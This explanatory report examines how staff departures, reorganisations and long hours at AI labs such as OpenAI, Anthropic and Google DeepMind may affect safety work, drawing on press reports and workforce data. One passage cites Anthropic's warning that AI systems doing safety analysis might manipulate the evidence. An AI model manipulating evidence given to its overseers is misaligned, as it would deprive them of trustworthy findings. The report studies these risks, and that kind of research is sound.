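# Staff retention and working conditions at AI labs and their effect on safety work

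## Safety work at AI labs and how losing staff could affect it

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides the engineers who make the models more capable, each lab employs people who do safety work, which is research and practice intended to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out the company's procedures for regulators in California and the European Union, covers the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

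Since 2024, a number of safety researchers, and some of the executives who managed them, have left AI labs, some quietly and some with public warnings. The labs compete for a small pool of researchers, many of whom report very long hours. It is hard to establish whether any of this makes safety work worse, partly because "safety work" covers several different jobs, and losing a particular person would harm some of them much more than others.

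### What safety staff do

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. The most ambitious work concerns systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI's former Superalignment team, for instance, had the task of finding ways "to steer and control AI systems much smarter than us" (Fortune, 2025). Other work is more routine. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's published rules for catastrophic risk), Anthropic plans systematic assessments of how its Claude models tend to behave. Staff study the models' internal workings and stage attacks to check that their own auditing methods catch what they should. The open-ended research depends far more on individuals than a written assessment does, because a colleague can repeat the assessment, while nobody has a procedure for the research and much of the skill lies in sensing which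 experiments are worth running.

To test a model for dangerous abilities, staff start from a threat model, a description of how an AI model might do serious harm or help someone else do it, and then define tiers of ability. In OpenAI's scheme for cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model is roughly as helpful as public resources, while a Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Before release, staff run automated tests on the model, having set in advance the scores that would signal it may have reached a new tier. Some of these tests can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. Staff therefore add attacks by human experts and evaluations by outside organisations, and OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment".

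Some kinds of testing depend more on individual staff than others. When OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, it described a growing suite of automated evaluations to keep up with frequent releases, plus expert-led "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measure the right things. The automated suite keeps running after its builder leaves, but a deep dive needs the expert. Automated scores also depend partly on the tester, because better tools and techniques can draw more ability out of the same model. For that reason, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound. Test results also inform decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that after extra rounds of testing the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it needed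 stronger safeguards.

Safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include classifiers (programs that screen for harmful use), monitoring after release, and human review. A classifier keeps working after its author resigns, at least until attackers find a way round it. Staying ahead of attackers requires people who are very good at finding such workarounds themselves. Anthropic aims to have staff who are better at this than all the outside participants in its bounty programmes combined.

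Labs also need staff to write up their safety work. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. At OpenAI, one person, David Robinson, led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Anthropic's in-house experts also draft a broader Risk Report every three to six months, which colleagues check for weak methods and gaps. A newcomer can use past reports as a template, but they are less helpful for identifying which reassuring claims in the last report rested on weak tests.

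The remaining job is advising on whether to release a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee who runs the policy, decide together and then inform the board. Tests do sometimes stop a launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI had just shelved a launch of Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. These posts formally continue when their holders leave, but a successor may lack the standing to tell a chief executive to wait. This makes release advice, like alignment research, unusually sensitive to the loss of particular people.

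AI systems may come to do much of this analysis, which would make a lab less dependent on any one analyst. Anthropic anticipates this shift but warns that systems capable of the analysis might also be able to manipulate the evidence. Their findings would therefore need very strict checking, presumably by people who know the subject well.

### Kinds of exit

A lab can lose safety staff in several ways, and a count of people leaving the company captures only some of them.

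Robinson chose to resign in October 2026, but in a dismissal the company decides, and the two sides often dispute the reason. CNN (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and denied any link with issues she had raised. In autumn 2026 it parted with three more safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports a former colleague's objection that the crucial question was what kind of information it was, which OpenAI had not specified. Such disputes make counts of exits hard to interpret, because firing someone for misconduct is weak evidence about a lab's attitude to safety, firing someone for dissent is strong evidence, and outsiders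 can seldom tell which has happened.

Staff who transfer internally from safety work to other work stay at the lab but no longer contribute to safety. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reported in April 2025 that two successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had moved to other work at the company. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later moved to healthcare applications. Neither move would count toward the company's attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year.

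A lab can also close a team without losing any staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each area all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people still count as a team. Constantin worried that "no single team now holds the whole picture", which could be a loss even if every expert stayed.

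Staff departures and reorganisations can also happen together. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's previous head of safety left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. If the safety work changes after that, the departure, the new reporting line or both could be the cause.

### How departures and strain could do harm

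Losing staff can affect safety work most directly through the loss of tacit knowledge, which people have but never write down. Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the 12 reports. After only three and a half years, he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He would have been the natural person to ask why the framework was written as it was. The loss is worse where records are poor, and a former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed" and that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether anyone had done it.

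A project can end when its leaders leave. The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team the same month. The remaining researchers might have continued under new leaders, so the closure was management's choice as well as a result of the departures.

Departures can also leave fewer people to argue for caution when a decision is close. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role" who had any real power. If that is right, transferring this one researcher removed nearly all the internal influence in favor of a delay.

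The effect of departures on recruitment is hard to observe because people who never apply can't be counted. The closest visible evidence is that some departures contribute to others. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that Rosie Campbell resigned from OpenAI citing a shift in its culture since many pivotal colleagues had left. A candidate weighing an offer can draw the same conclusion from the same news. Labs do fill vacancies, but the new hires may differ from the people they replace. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described safety researchers who fear that if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place".

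Poor conditions could do damage even if nobody left, because tired people make mistakes. Robinson's essay comes closest to an insider's account of this. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought that a company which "sprints from one launch to the next" was not taking enough care. As Constantin summarised it, he wanted to borrow the nuclear industry's layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. His complaint is about haste rather than fatigue. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's safety testers were given days for work that used to take months, and even a well-rested team will miss things at that pace. An OpenAI spokesperson suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. Neither the essay nor the newspaper report identifies an error that an exhausted employee made.

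### How departures could help

Researchers who leave a lab usually keep working elsewhere and take their methods with them. Safety staff who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, joined them in August 2024. His move was a loss for OpenAI but may not have been one for the field as a whole, which gains when a new employer gives the same person more time or computing power. Such gains can be brief, as Schulman left Anthropic for a startup within about six months.

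Other departing staff join organisations that check the labs. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent body that assesses risks from AI systems. He argued that the public will not find the political will to restrain AI development while it cannot see what happens inside the companies, and that somebody has to show independent checks are possible. Governments also recruit former lab staff. The News International noted that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, served as chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute. People who move to these outside roles can examine AI systems and publish their findings, but they depend on the labs for access to unreleased models and have no vote on a launch.

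Staff who leave can, however, speak publicly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for resigning in 2024. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit over the danger of human extinction, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, described a surge of public attention in the days that followed. The resignation was not the only cause, because the chief executives of leading labs called for a slowdown in the same period. Some readers also distrust people who resign. 爱范儿 quoted commenters on Robinson's essay who wanted anyone resigning on grounds of conscience to disclose how much company stock they had held and cashed in.

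New staff also affect safety work because they don't know the history behind existing rules, which is useful when a rule is out of date but harmful when it is still needed. OpenAI deliberately rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group in one-year terms to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives", according to a spokesperson quoted by Obsolete. Candela, who arrived as Preparedness's second head, helped prepare the revised framework of April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

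### Separating cause from coincidence

All these effects are plausible, and most could occur at once. They are hard to measure, mainly because a lab that gives safety less priority may both lose safety staff and do less safety work. Departures and reduced safety work would then be correlated even if the departures themselves did no harm.

Departures from a safety team can be blamed for a drop in output that was mostly caused by a lack of resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the standard example. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he described disagreements with OpenAI's leadership that came before his exit. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power the company had promised it, so the work was already short of resources when its leaders left. Suppose a lab halves a ten-person safety team's computing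 budget, and the team's output drops from 20 experiments a quarter to 10. Two members then resign in protest, and output drops to 9. Someone comparing the start of the year with the end sees that a fifth of the staff and more than half the output are gone, and may well blame the resignations for the whole drop, although they account for only one of the eleven lost experiments.

Here the decline in the work also helps to cause the departures, the reverse of what most commentary assumes. Robinson's case is similar, since he left because he already judged the level of care too low. A third factor can also cause both the decline and the departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. Such pressure would reduce the number of papers and push out their authors, whether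 or not losing the authors had any further effect. Growth can also make harmful departures look harmless, because a lab that is expanding fast might lose more people and do more safety work in the same year.

Dated records can help show whether resignations caused a decline in safety work. If budgets, scheduled tests or publications fell before anyone resigned, the resignations did not start the decline. But researchers who have decided to leave may ease off months earlier, and managers may plan a closure long before they announce it, so the order of events is not enough to establish the cause. Better evidence comes from comparing projects that lost a member with similar projects in the same lab that did not, over the same period. Both groups work under the same leadership, so a general loss of interest in safety should affect them equally, and any extra decline in the first group points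 to the departure. This method fails if managers had chosen particular projects to cut resources for. The clearest evidence comes from natural experiments, such as a sudden death, in which a project loses a colleague for reasons unrelated to the employer's priorities.

Testimony is valuable for understanding motives and details, but it suffers from selection bias, because people with a grievance are more likely to publish an account than people who left for reasons unrelated to the work. Those who stay are not necessarily content either. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues still at Anthropic were "terrified" by the risks of the systems they were building, so a low departure rate is poor evidence that the work is going well.

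Publication dates are one measure of safety work that doesn't rely on the opinions of the people who do it. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the accompanying safety report, and released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and to disclosing in those reports any safety goals it has missed. Outsiders can compare publication dates with the dates the responsible staff left, to see whether reports became later or less detailed afterwards, beyond the existing trend.

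## Workforce data: how long people stay and where they go

Most public figures on staff turnover at AI labs come from two firms that analyze large numbers of online career profiles. SignalFire is an American venture capital firm that tracks technology workers to find investments and help the companies it funds recruit. Zeki Data is a British company that sells data on AI talent. In a press release, Zeki Data (2025) called its dataset the most accurate of its kind ever created. Neither firm set out to study safety work, but their figures give a rough idea of how many people a lab loses in an ordinary year, which is the baseline needed to judge whether a safety team's losses are unusual.

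### How many new hires stay for two years

The most widely repeated numbers come from SignalFire (2025), which calculated the share of each company's recruits who were still there two years after joining. This two-year retention rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update promptly. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because neither had existed throughout the period it examined, 2023 and 2024. Meta's AI researchers have no separate company page on LinkedIn, so the 64% covers all of Meta and is better read as a benchmark for big technology companies than as a figure for an AI lab.

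Press coverage made the figures look more current than they were. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described Anthropic's 80% as the retention rate for people hired over the previous two years, but someone hired six months ago could not yet have stayed for two years. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) gave the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees, according to *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha), so its 80% probably describes about a hundred people. If each of a hundred people has an 80% chance of staying, the number who stay will usually be between 72 and 88. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could therefore easily be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for its 13-point lead over OpenAI, which had 375 employees in February 2023.

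It is harder to say whether that lead has lasted. Anthropic's earliest recruits joined a small startup that former OpenAI staff had founded out of concern about safety, and people who join a company of thousands shortly before it goes public may have other motives. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cited a source who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about recruits coming for the money. SignalFire was still using the 80% figure in January 2026, and its next annual survey, SignalFire (2026), has no new retention rates for the labs.

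According to the 2026 survey, about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. The labs' two-year retention figures can be converted to yearly losses by assuming that the same percentage of remaining recruits leaves in each of the two years. One-year retention is then the square root of two-year retention, which gives yearly losses of 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind and 18% at OpenAI.

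All three are above 9%, but the comparison is unfair to the labs because the 9% covers engineers with any length of service, including long-settled staff, while the labs' figures cover only recruits in their first two years. Meta is one of the 12 companies, and the calculation used for the labs puts its yearly loss of recruits at 20%. A better comparison comes from SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), which found that just over 52% of engineers at major technology companies stayed for four years, down from nearly 59% in 2015. At a steady rate of loss, about 72% would remain after two years. Anthropic and DeepMind were keeping somewhat more of their recruits than that and OpenAI somewhat fewer, so none of the three appears to be going through a mass departure.

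### Why arrivals per departure is a poor measure of retention

Zeki shared newer figures with Fortune. Fortune's article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a catch-all title at some labs. It excluded managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and anyone in a non-technical job.

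Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each person who leaves. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios of hires to departures depend at least as much on how fast a company is hiring as on how loyal its staff are. If a company loses a share *a* of its staff in a year and still grows by a share *g*, it must have hired *a* + *g*, so the ratio is (*a* + *g*)/*a*, or 1 + *g*/*a*. With 10% attrition, a company growing by 10% a year has a ratio of 2 to 1. A company growing by 150% has a ratio of 16 to 1, although its employees are just as likely to leave. Growth rates at the labs differ by about that much. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff grew by about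 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind, while such hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022.

The ratio of hires to departures has swung in the same way in other industries. Walker (2025) found in *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025* that American financial-technology startups hired 4.2 people for each one who left in early 2021, at the height of a hiring boom. By 2025 startups in many industries were shrinking, and even hardware, the fastest-growing common sector in Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, had a ratio of only 1.7. A high ratio during a hiring boom is therefore not good evidence that workers are unusually loyal to their employers.

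In May 2025, Meta had the lowest retention rate of the four companies that SignalFire compared. Three months later, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported new SignalFire data in which Meta was "Best in Show" because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Both results can be right, since a company can lose recruits quickly and replace them even faster.

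When the growth rate *g* is known, the formula also gives attrition, which equals *g* / (ratio − 1). Zeki's numbers then imply that Anthropic loses about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are loose because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods, but they rank the two labs in the same order as SignalFire's 11% and 18%, and they draw on a later and different group of people.

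The same check counts against another published figure. SignalFire's August 2025 report said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing engineers. If that meant three arrivals per departure, a lab growing by 150% a year would lose the equivalent of 75% of its starting staff annually. Such losses are incompatible with a two-year retention rate of 80%. Zeki's ratio of 22 to 1 is much more plausible for Anthropic.

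DeepMind's fall from 12 hires per departure to 2 is hard to interpret because both figures are questionable. The first looks too high to be ordinary recruitment. If 3% of staff leave in a quarter, a ratio of 12 to 1 requires the lab to grow by a third in three months. Google announced the merger of its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of that quarter, and Brain researchers who changed their employer's name on their profiles could have looked like new hires. The second figure is uncertain because Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, partway through the third quarter. Some deterioration is likely, given how many senior people left that summer, but a lab with a ratio of 2 to 1 is still growing, by 12% a year if 12% of its staff leave annually.

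### Why so many staff are new

Tenure may matter more for safety work than the departure rate, because tacit knowledge takes years to build. Fast growth reduces the share of long-serving staff even when nobody leaves.

A lab that starts the year with 100 employees, a one-year retention rate *r* and growth *g* has 100(1 + *g*) employees a year later, of whom 100*r* were there at the start. Everyone else is new, so the share of staff hired in the past year is 1 − *r*/(1 + *g*). The table combines the one-year retention rates derived from SignalFire's figures with Zeki's growth rates. Its last two columns repeat the calculation as if nobody had left, and as if the lab had only replaced its leavers.

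| Lab | One-year retention | Yearly growth | Staff hired in the past year | If nobody left | If the lab did not grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 89% | 152% | 65% | 60% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 82% | 97% | 58% | 49% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 88% | 27% | 30% | 21% | 12% |

More than half the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would have been there for less than a year, mostly because of growth. Perfect retention would lower Anthropic's share of newcomers by only about four percentage points. Even if a lab lost no staff, its workforce would have little institutional memory for as long as it kept doubling in size.

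These estimates for a typical year combine sources that cover different people and years. SignalFire followed employees of all kinds who joined between 2021 and early 2023, while Zeki counted only researchers and engineers and tracked their numbers into 2026. The mismatch matters little for Anthropic, because its share of newcomers depends mostly on growth. If one-year retention were as low as 70%, that share would rise from 65% to 72%. The mismatch affects DeepMind's figure more. If the lab now loses 12% of its staff a year and hires two people for each one who leaves, about 21% of its staff are new, and departures contribute about as much to that share as growth does.

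Anthropic's own numbers support the estimate. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the registration filing for its share sale, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That was five times as many as at the end of 2024, according to an amended version of the filing cited in 杨's *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026). A fivefold increase in 21 months is about 150% a year, almost exactly Zeki's rate, although it covers the whole company. Even if nobody had left, only a fifth of Anthropic's staff could have been there for 21 months.

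The arithmetic also explains David Robinson's remark that, after three and a half years, he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. At OpenAI's rates of growth and retention, only about 5% of staff would have been there that long. Even if nobody had left, the share would have been only 9%.

If a safety team had grown at the same pace as OpenAI's technical staff and now had 20 members, about eight of them would have been there a year ago and three or four two years ago. If one of those three or four resigned, attrition would be only 5%, but the team would lose at least a quarter of the people who remember its work from two years ago. Safety teams may grow faster or slower than the labs around them, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a lab should probably worry less about its overall departure rate than about which few people leave.

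### Where people go

People who leave one leading lab often join another. Nolan reported that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% went elsewhere, and some of the best-known leavers founded startups.

Anthropic was already the main beneficiary two years earlier. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio with DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. If these figures are simple counts of moves, they may exaggerate how much engineers preferred Anthropic, because a bigger company has more people who might leave. By Pasricha's numbers, OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300. If employees of each company had been equally likely to move to the other, there would have been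 about two and a half moves to Anthropic for each one back. That would leave a preference of roughly three to one, which is still large. SignalFire also pointed out that DeepMind's bigger and longer-serving staff made it a natural place to recruit from.

More recent reports describe staff moving in several directions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave* confirmed that three Meta engineers with offers from Anthropic had received large counter-offers. All three left, one of them a month after agreeing to stay. Axios reported that some of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense also soon left, a few of them for OpenAI. At Thinking Machines Lab, the startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, four co-founders left within a year.

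Lilian Weng, one of those four, is an example of how little records of moves between companies reveal about safety. She was OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety until 2024. In the summer of 2026 she left Thinking Machines, saying that the role of co-founder was affecting her health, and Axios relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If the report described her new job accurately, a table of staff flows would count her as returning to OpenAI even though she had not returned to its safety group.

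Restrictions on publishing may have contributed to DeepMind's staff losses. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's hiring and retention had worsened as it tightened its publication rules, which included a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. The Financial Times had reported that the new process made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in products, as much safety research does. But rivals were also offering a lot of money in the same period, and the timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

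Nolan reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, because specialists in those areas made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind had two joiners for every leaver, so for every 100 departures it would lose 19 of these specialists and gain 31. On those figures, it ended the year with more of them than it started with.

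The same caution applies to DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Competitors opening offices and hiring heavily could have caused this drop even if DeepMind had recruited as many people as before.

### Safety staff in the data

Neither dataset separates safety staff from other staff. SignalFire's retention rates cover whole companies, which now employ many people outside research. Across six leading labs, SignalFire found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of staff, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%. Zeki's narrower selection is more relevant, but it puts a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities in the same category as an engineer who makes them run faster.

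Zeki also excludes many of the people whose departure would matter most. Heads of safety would not appear because they are executives or managers, and policy advisers would not appear because their jobs are non-technical. Neither dataset shows internal transfers, such as those of OpenAI's two Preparedness heads.

Teams sometimes lose people at about the same rate as their company, but not consistently enough for company averages to be a good substitute for team data. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, listed 29 authors. Thirteen have left the lab, which Nolan described as heavy losses, but SignalFire's figures imply a yearly loss of 12%, and at that rate about 13 of the 29 would have left within five years anyway. Reassignment probably did more to break up the group, since DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects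 in a single year, according to the Financial Times.

Only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Meta's Llama model still worked at Meta in August 2025, according to Jackson. At the company-wide retention rate, eight would have remained. People who write famous papers get more job offers than most employees, but safety researchers at leading labs aren't typical employees either. A safety team could lose most of its members while the company's overall retention rate stayed high.

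People can also be slow to update their public profiles. Jackson reported that two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had apparently left Anthropic for Meta without updating theirs, so a count based on profiles would still have included them as Anthropic staff. Nolan noted in 2025 that DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete terms for six to 12 months on full pay. These researchers have stopped working for the lab but may still list it as their employer. Such delays make retention look better than it is, especially in the most recent months.

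A dataset limited to safety staff would solve some of these problems, but safety teams are small. A team of 30 with a true attrition rate of 10% loses three people in an average year, and would lose six or more in about one year in 14 by chance. Six resignations in a year would therefore not prove that anything had changed, though they would make news. The closest thing to a public count of departures among safety staff is a former employee's 2024 estimate that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on OpenAI's long-term safety had left within months. Ordinary turnover at the rates SignalFire and Zeki found cannot explain a loss that large.

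## Press reports and surveys on working hours and strain

Public evidence on working hours and strain at AI labs consists mostly of three news reports published between October 2025 and September 2026, a few accounts by people in the industry, and one small survey. Career profiles show when someone left a lab, but not how many hours they worked there or whether the job was making them ill.

### Reported hours

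In the Wall Street Journal article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) described a core group of AI researchers and executives who faced "a relentless grind". Top people at the largest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week, and several compared the situation to war. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* repeated comments from two researchers named in the Journal article, Josh Batson of Anthropic and Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind. Sewak said "there doesn't seem to be any kind of natural stopping point".

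A 100-hour week means working more than 14 hours a day with no day off, which leaves someone who sleeps eight hours a night less than two hours a day for meals, travel and everything else. People at the top of the range must either sleep too little or count activities that others would not call work. Work and leisure are hard to separate in this job. The Journal's article opens with Batson, who no longer has time for social media and gets a comparable thrill from reading about colleagues' theories and experiments on Anthropic's internal chat, which he could count as either.

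The Journal's reporters described such weeks among a narrow group of workers, though the headline in PYMNTS suggests they are normal. JL (2025), in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results Rises*, reposted a passage that attributes the "breakneck pace" to a subset of workers, those who improve the core models or build new abilities into products. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) also describes the overwork as limited to a small circle of experts in great demand, some of whom earn seven figures. The range of 80 to 100 hours is therefore weak evidence of how long a typical employee works at a lab with thousands of staff.

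The BBC's report of 10 August 2026 drew on accounts from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, most of them anonymous. According to TechSpot, a technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025 had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and went in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". The same person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI startup, and much longer hours during sprints before a release or deadline.

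The BBC's highest figure, more than 90 hours, comes from sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot's summary implies that staff could keep up this pace for weeks at a time. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* more cautiously reports that some sprints lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. The difference matters because one 90-hour week in a month-long sprint is a much lighter load than four in a row.

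The former OpenAI employee also described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. This is one person's account, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC's requests for comment. If the account is accurate, these conditions could directly affect safety work, because an employee who fears a bad review has a reason not to ask for another week of testing.

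Meta employees told the BBC that managers had moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which staff called being "drafted". A former employee said the only way to refuse was to quit. Meta has reportedly softened this approach since. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026 and spoke under his own name, said Google had shifted processors and memory to AI projects, so other internal systems failed more often and engineers worked through the night to fix them. His sleep and health have improved since he left. Shali's account suggests that a race to build AI can also exhaust people who don't work on the models, and that some of them leave for this reason.

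Some leaders explicitly ask for long hours. In a leaked memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin asked the staff who develop its Gemini models to work 60 hours a week, according to a New York Times story relayed by the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. Brin called 60 hours the sweet spot for productivity, and the weeks described in the Journal's article are longer than that. The Journal also found startups whose employment contracts included an expectation of more than 80 hours a week. American federal law allows this because it does not limit adults' working hours. In China, a mandatory 72-hour week has been illegal since 2021.

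AI tools have not obviously shortened the working week. In 2026 OpenAI encouraged other companies to experiment with four-day weeks at full pay, but the former employee said that OpenAI itself had not tried one during their time there. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed workers at an American technology company for eight months and found that those who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and continued later into the day. They also spent time checking the AI's output. Safety staff who hand part of their analysis to AI systems will have to do the same checking, and skipping it is riskier in their work.

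### Long hours by choice

Many of the people the Journal interviewed said the pace had worn them down and kept them from their families and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice. Batson called his subject "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". He studies the internal workings of AI models, which Anthropic treats as part of its safety research. Sewak said she did not want to leave good ideas unexplored and spent her free time on them.

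Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo language models, wrote about the same pull in *Burning out* (Interconnects). He thinks plenty of the social media talk about working hours is for show, but that enough of it is real and it affects him and his friends. He compared the work to his years in a championship rowing crew at university, when 20 hours of training a week on top of full-time study could feel easy because he loved it.

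Lambert also explained why it has become harder to choose to work less. One or two people used to run processes that now take whole teams, and he has to keep far more technical detail in his head than he did a few years ago. The best researchers feel they will fall behind if they stop. A doctoral student who was spending Saturday catching up for an industry internship replied to the essay, "Nobody is forcing me," but said it felt like being either "all in" or shut out of every interesting project.

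Hours can be voluntary in this sense even if everyone would prefer shorter ones. Suppose each researcher on a team would rather work 50 hours a week if the others did too, but managers rank people against their colleagues. Anyone who cuts back alone drops in the ranking, so they all work 80 hours, and each can truthfully say that nobody made them. The "cut-throat" reviews that the BBC's source described would produce this kind of pressure. The interviews can't show how much of the overwork comes from competition and how much from enjoyment.

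People who love the work may stay for years despite the hours, which could help explain how a lab like Anthropic can have both 90-hour sprints and low attrition. But long hours can still harm the work of people who enjoy it. Lambert noticed that as his burnout deepened, his writing got worse and he became slower to spot technical dead ends. Studies of long hours in other jobs can test this effect more rigorously.

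### Stress at Britain's AI Security Institute

The most specific press report about safety staff concerns Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models independently of the companies that build them. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's employees had taken leave or received professional counseling because of psychological difficulties. 이 (2026) summarized the story for a Korean newspaper in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, citing four people with knowledge of the matter who attributed the strain to the intense testing before each new model and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

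According to the Korean headline, AI developers are taking sick leave and resigning one after another. This describes the institute inaccurately, because its staff test models that companies have developed. The Financial Times also described anxiety and exhaustion more widely among researchers who study the dangers of AI.

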